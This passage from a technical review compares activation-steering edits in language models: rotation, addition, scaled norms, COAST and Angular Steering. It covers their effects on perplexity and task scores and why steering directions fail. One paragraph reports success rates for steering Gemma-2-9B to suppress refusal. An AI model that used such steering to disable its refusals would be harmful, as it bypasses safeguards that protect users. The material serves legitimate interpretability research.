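| 0.3 | 17.5° | 95% | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 87% | 1.15 |
| 0.7 | 44.4° | 71% | 1.40 |

At low targets the two edits are nearly identical, and Aparin and Gaintseva found that they performed about equally on every measure. At high targets, matched rotation damaged the models far more: perplexity was usually much higher and MMLU accuracy lower. The two edits had similar effects on the target behaviour on average, although results varied between models and datasets. At γ = 0.5, matched rotation had the strongest effect of the five main edits. Keeping the norm constant therefore made little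 difference to whether steering worked, but it made the side effects much worse at high targets, which is the opposite of what the case for rotation predicts.

Ordinary and rescaled addition are a second pair that differ only in norm, but with this pair, restoring the old norm after adding a fixed α hardly changed the task effect or the perplexity at most targets. Ordinary addition should have increased the norm about as much as in the first pair, since a typical token's norm also has to grow by about 40 per cent to reach a score of 0.7 by addition. If keeping the norm is harmful, rescaled addition should have been clearly worse than ordinary addition.

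Aparin and Gaintseva compared two edits that keep the norm constant, fixed-angle rotation and rescaled addition, with both set to the same average score. At high target scores, fixed-angle rotation produced much higher perplexity. They conclude that the distribution of the changes in direction across tokens matters, as well as their average size.

The results could conflict because the two methods turn tokens by different amounts. The researchers set the fixed coefficients using activations from the steering datasets but measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, where the same α may turn tokens less. The matched edits move every token to the target score, whatever the text. If the norm matters only for tokens that have turned a long way, it would matter more for the matched edits.

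The other possible explanation involves the first token, which acts as an attention sink. Its norm is so large that a fixed α barely turns it. The matched edits and fixed-angle rotation turn it as far as any other token if they cover the first position. Because many later tokens attend to it, this could cause a lot of damage, leaving more for a larger norm to undo. Repeating the experiment with the first token unsteered would test this explanation, and measuring the scores that each edit reaches on the Wikipedia passages would test the other.

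### Choosing the norm separately

Scaled rotation gives more direct evidence because it holds γ fixed and varies only β. Aparin and Gaintseva tried four values of β. The table shows the average perplexity ratio and the number of runs, out of 70, in which β = 1.2 gave the lowest perplexity.

| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Runs won by 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 10 |
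| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 62 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 70 |

Seven models, four datasets and two folds make only 56 runs, so the sweep's 70 runs must include some beyond the stated design. Many of the runs also share a model or a dataset, so the 70 wins out of 70 are not independent. The direction of the effect is still clear. At γ = 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity about 1.8-fold. The 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, with its ratio falling from 453 to 282.

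The next table gives the change in the task measure compared with the unsteered model, in percentage points.

| γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2.0 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | +6.5 | +6.0 | +6.2 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | +6.7 | +7.1 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | +2.3 | +3.5 | +3.9 | +4.8 |

No row varies by more than 2.5 points, so β mainly affects the damage and γ mainly sets the strength of the behaviour. This supports describing a steering edit with two numbers.

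But the large benefit from β appears only where steering has already failed. A perplexity ratio of 83.5 would take a model from a perplexity of 10 to 835, making its text unusable. The task effect is also smaller at γ = 0.7 than at 0.3, so there is no reason to steer that hard with any of these norms. Going from 0.3 to 0.5 gains about one point on the task but roughly quadruples perplexity. At 0.3, the most sensible of the four targets, changing β from 1.0 to 1.2 lowers perplexity by about 1 per cent.

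These averages may exaggerate the damage in a typical run, because a few very high ratios, such as one model's 453, can raise a mean a great deal. Even so, the evidence suggests that choosing a moderate γ matters much more than choosing the norm.

### Why a longer vector might help

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that the norm reflects how much information a token's vector can hold. Strong steering at a constant norm uses much of that capacity for the concept and leaves less for the topic, the grammar and whatever else fluent text requires. Lengthening the vector would restore some of the lost capacity.

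This can't be literally true of the next sublayer, which receives the same input for every β. Raising β does reduce the weight of later outputs, so any benefit must come from that reduction. The likely reason is that strong steering gives the later sublayers inputs unlike any they received in training, so their outputs become unreliable and the model does better when they have less weight. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and the experiments do not test it.

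The pattern in the two tables is at least consistent with it. At γ = 0.1 the inputs are nearly normal and the later sublayers' outputs are useful, so weakening those outputs makes perplexity slightly worse. It also lowers the task gain, from 2.0 points at β = 0.9 to 0.8 at β = 1.2, as one would expect if the later sublayers help turn a small edit into changed behaviour. At γ = 0.5 and above, weakening the outputs improves both perplexity and task gain.

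The capacity hypothesis may also hold in a modified form, in which the old content of the stream needs to keep its usual weight relative to later outputs. Rotation to γ = 0.7 reduces this weight because it shrinks the old content to 71 per cent of its length, while later outputs keep theirs. Matched addition preserves the weight exactly. For tokens starting at c = 0, scaled rotation also preserves it when β is 1.05 at γ = 0.3, 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7.

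Larger norms could help separate the two accounts. Increasing β beyond these values should not help if the old content only needs its usual weight back, but it may help if the later outputs are harmful. At γ = 0.3, β = 1.2 won more runs than the three smaller values together, which slightly favours the second account, but the differences in perplexity are tiny. The sweep stopped at β = 1.2, well short of the 1.40 needed to separate the accounts at γ = 0.7. Values of 1.4 and 2 would be easy to test.

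The best norm probably also depends on the layer. An edit three-quarters of the way through the model does relatively little harm by weakening the sublayers that remain. The same β applied a third of the way through would weaken many more sublayers, including ones needed to determine the model's output. Aparin and Gaintseva acknowledge that they tested only one layer and that their results don't provide a rule for choosing β in a new model.

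### Is the shortest turn the best one?

An edit can keep both its norm and its score while moving out of the plane of h and s. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by replacing v, the direction of the part of h across s, with a mixture of v and another direction q at right angles to both:

h′ = r(γs + √(1 − γ²)(cos δ · v + sin δ · q))

When δ is 0, this is matched rotation, which takes the shortest path to the target score. The table shows how performance changed relative to matched rotation. If the values of δ are in radians, they are about 6° and 11°.

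| δ | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity compared with δ = 0 | ×1.22 | ×1.05 | ×1.06 | ×1.23 |
| Change in MMLU accuracy, points | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Random choices of q did the least damage overall. Principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, did the most damage, raising perplexity by 43 per cent at δ = −0.2. Steering directions from the other datasets fell in between. The norm and the concept score were the same throughout, so neither can explain the damage.

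The test does not fully support the researchers' conclusion that the shortest path is also the best one in practice. Moving along q adds a change unrelated to the target, so most choices of q should be harmful, but a well-chosen q might still help by undoing a side effect of the rotation.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, present a method that looks for such corrections. This is COAST, which the previous section mentioned briefly. Among all vectors with the original norm and the target score, it chooses the one that minimizes

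(h′ − h)ᵀ Σ (h′ − h)

where Σ is the average of hhᵀ over activations on reference text. This makes a change expensive if it lies along a direction that the model uses strongly and often. If all directions were equally expensive, the answer would be the shortest turn.

For example, take a vector of length 1 that lies entirely along v, and suppose the model has another feature in the direction 0.6s + 0.8q. Rotating the vector to γ = 0.3 along the shortest path also raises its alignment with that feature from 0 to 0.18. Moving it by −0.225 along q brings that alignment back to 0, but to keep the norm at 1, the component along v must shrink from 0.954 to 0.927.

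In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between this measure of damage and the model's accuracy on six benchmarks. COAST also steered more successfully than the shortest rotation while preserving performance. Both edits keep the norm constant, so the improvement must come from the choice of direction. The off-arc test could not have revealed this improvement because none of its directions was chosen to cancel side effects.

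### Addition and rotation in other studies

Two independent studies compared addition with Angular Steering. Xenos and colleagues added a difference-of-means vector at relative strength. They tried a range of strengths for addition and angles for rotation, then reported the strongest effect that kept fluency and prompt-following scores both above 85 out of 100. The table shows how strongly the text expressed a chosen emotion or personality trait, as rated out of 100 by a judge model.

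| Model | Emotion, unsteered | Addition | Angular Steering | Personality, unsteered | Addition | Angular Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 58.6 | 18.1 | 66.9 | 75.2 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 61.9 | 22.3 | 67.7 | 77.2 | 70.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 78.9 | 27.2 | 60.7 | 77.2 | 62.8 |

Angular Steering barely changed the ratings. The gap between addition and Angular Steering was smaller for truthfulness in Gemma, where addition scored 84.8, Angular Steering 82.1, and the unsteered model 79.5.

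Nguyen and colleagues report a similar contrast for refusal in Gemma-2-9B. Addition succeeded in 30 to 40 per cent of cases but reduced the model's benchmark performance by 10 to 20 per cent. Angular Steering preserved performance but succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of cases.

Angular Steering's fixed plane also limits the concept score it can reach, so these weak effects should not be blamed on the constant norm. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the low success rate to this restriction. The implementation may matter too. Vu and Nguyen designed Angular Steering to act before every attention and MLP block, whereas Xenos and colleagues used one fixed layer per model for their steering vectors. If they also applied Angular Steering at only that layer, they tested a much weaker version of the method.

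Vu and Nguyen's own comparison, in the plane of h and s, found almost no difference between tuned addition and tuned rotation. Dang and Ngo claim that preserving the norm is essential, and they attribute Angular Steering's poor results in their test to a formula that they say changes the norm. According to the calculation in the previous section, that formula also preserves the norm, so their test does not show what changing it would do.

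A fair comparison also needs a common measure of strength. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measures strength by an edit's side effect on 200 neutral sentences, calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities with and without the edit. It compares directions at the same divergence, first with addition at relative strength and then with a gated rotation. The directions range continuously from a probe adjusted for how much activations vary within each class to the plain difference of means.

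Under rotation, the best intermediate direction steered Llama-3.1-8B towards truthfulness 73 per cent more strongly than the difference of means did, compared with only 1 per cent under addition. The gate is a more likely cause of this larger advantage than rotation itself. For one intermediate direction, the gate's average value was 0.21 on the neutral sentences and 0.43 on the truthfulness questions, so the edit was about twice as strong in the test as in the measurement used to match it. For the difference of means, the values were 0.57 and 0.64.

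For sentiment in Llama and Qwen, the gate stayed mostly closed, and the rotation never reached the required side effect across the relevant range of directions. The study did not test an ungated rotation, which would have separated the effect of the gate from that of the constant norm.

Results from the same study suggest that equal angles don't guarantee equal side effects. At a relative strength of 0.1, the side effect in Gemma-3-12B was about 100 times as large as in the other two models, so the study used a strength of 0.01 for Gemma instead. The study attributes this to Gemma's norm of about 40,000, compared with about 10 in Llama and 40 in Qwen. But relative strength already divides by the norm, so the norm's size alone shouldn't explain the difference. A more plausible explanation is that a few massive coordinates make up most of Gemma's norm. If so, an edit a tenth as long as the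 whole vector could be as large as all the other coordinates combined, even though it turns the vector by only 6°, and a rotation by the same angle would have the same problem.

### Failures that no norm rule can fix

Rescaling or rotating an activation cannot fix a steering direction that represents the wrong thing. Xenos and colleagues showed this by building steering vectors for ten concepts from two sets of examples, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90 per cent of its examples from a single group of topics. With the skewed examples, the difference-of-means vector had a cosine of 0.85 with the direction of the favoured topic, and its steering score fell from 0.57 to 0.31. The score runs from 0 to 2 and combines expression of the concept, relevance and fluency.

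Their own method filters out directions along which examples of other concepts also vary. On the skewed examples, it reduced the vector's cosine with the topic direction to 0.07 and scored 0.54. Using the topic labels to remove the topic direction gave 0.58. The filtered and unfiltered vectors used the same rule for scaling the edit by the norm, so the score recovered because the vector's direction changed.

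The same filtering helped in long conversations. Over 20 turns with Qwen3-8B, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent with the ordinary difference of means, which made the model repeat itself. With the filtered direction, it fell only from 93 to 80 per cent. The differences between the two directions are larger than any that changing the norm produced at a usable strength.

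A direction can also detect a concept well but steer poorly towards it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that the best probe was not the best steering direction in any of its six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe separated true from false answers well, with an AUC of about 0.96, but had 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference of means when their side effects were equal. The probe results that support the first premise therefore don't show that a particular direction will steer well.

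Some behaviours are hard to steer whichever examples researchers use. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) tested contrastive activation addition in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about the model's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences from individual training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Seven ways of wording the training prompts gave vectors with different directions but similar overall performance, so rewording the prompts is unlikely to fix a behaviour that steers badly. Braun concludes that a single direction is often too simple to represent the behaviour. Rotation towards s still uses a single direction, so it has the same problem.

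Even when a vector works on average, its effect differs between prompts. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, argue that some of this variation is unavoidable. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts must overlap, and different combinations of them can add up to the same vector. For example, if two concepts lie along the axes of a two-dimensional space, one unit of each gives (1, 1), but so does about 1.41 units of a third concept that lies along the diagonal. Two prompts may therefore need the same change in activation for different reasons, and respond differently to the same steering vector.

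To test this, they steered Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B towards 100 concepts. For each prompt, they computed the difference between its activation and the activation on a version that asked for the concept, and recorded the coefficient at which the concept first appeared in the steered text. If the difference vector determined how steering affects a prompt, prompts with similar vectors should need similar coefficients. At layer 9 of Gemma-2B, the correlation was −0.034, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

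The result fits the theory, but the lack of correlation could have other causes. The experiment added a plain multiple of the steering vector, so differences in r and c between prompts would also have changed the coefficient needed. Noise in judging when a concept first appears would weaken any correlation too. Repeating the test with every token matched to the same γ would remove the first cause.

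In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues split each steering vector into a part parallel to the prompt's own difference vector and a part perpendicular to it. Gradually removing the perpendicular part kept the text coherent at higher coefficients, but also made the concept appear later. The perpendicular part is therefore not just noise that a better estimate of s should remove.

This contrasts with Braun's finding that agreement between activation differences predicts reliability. However, Braun compared whole behaviours, averaging over many prompts, while Gao and colleagues compared individual prompts. A researcher may be able to predict that a behaviour will steer well overall without knowing which prompts will be exceptions.
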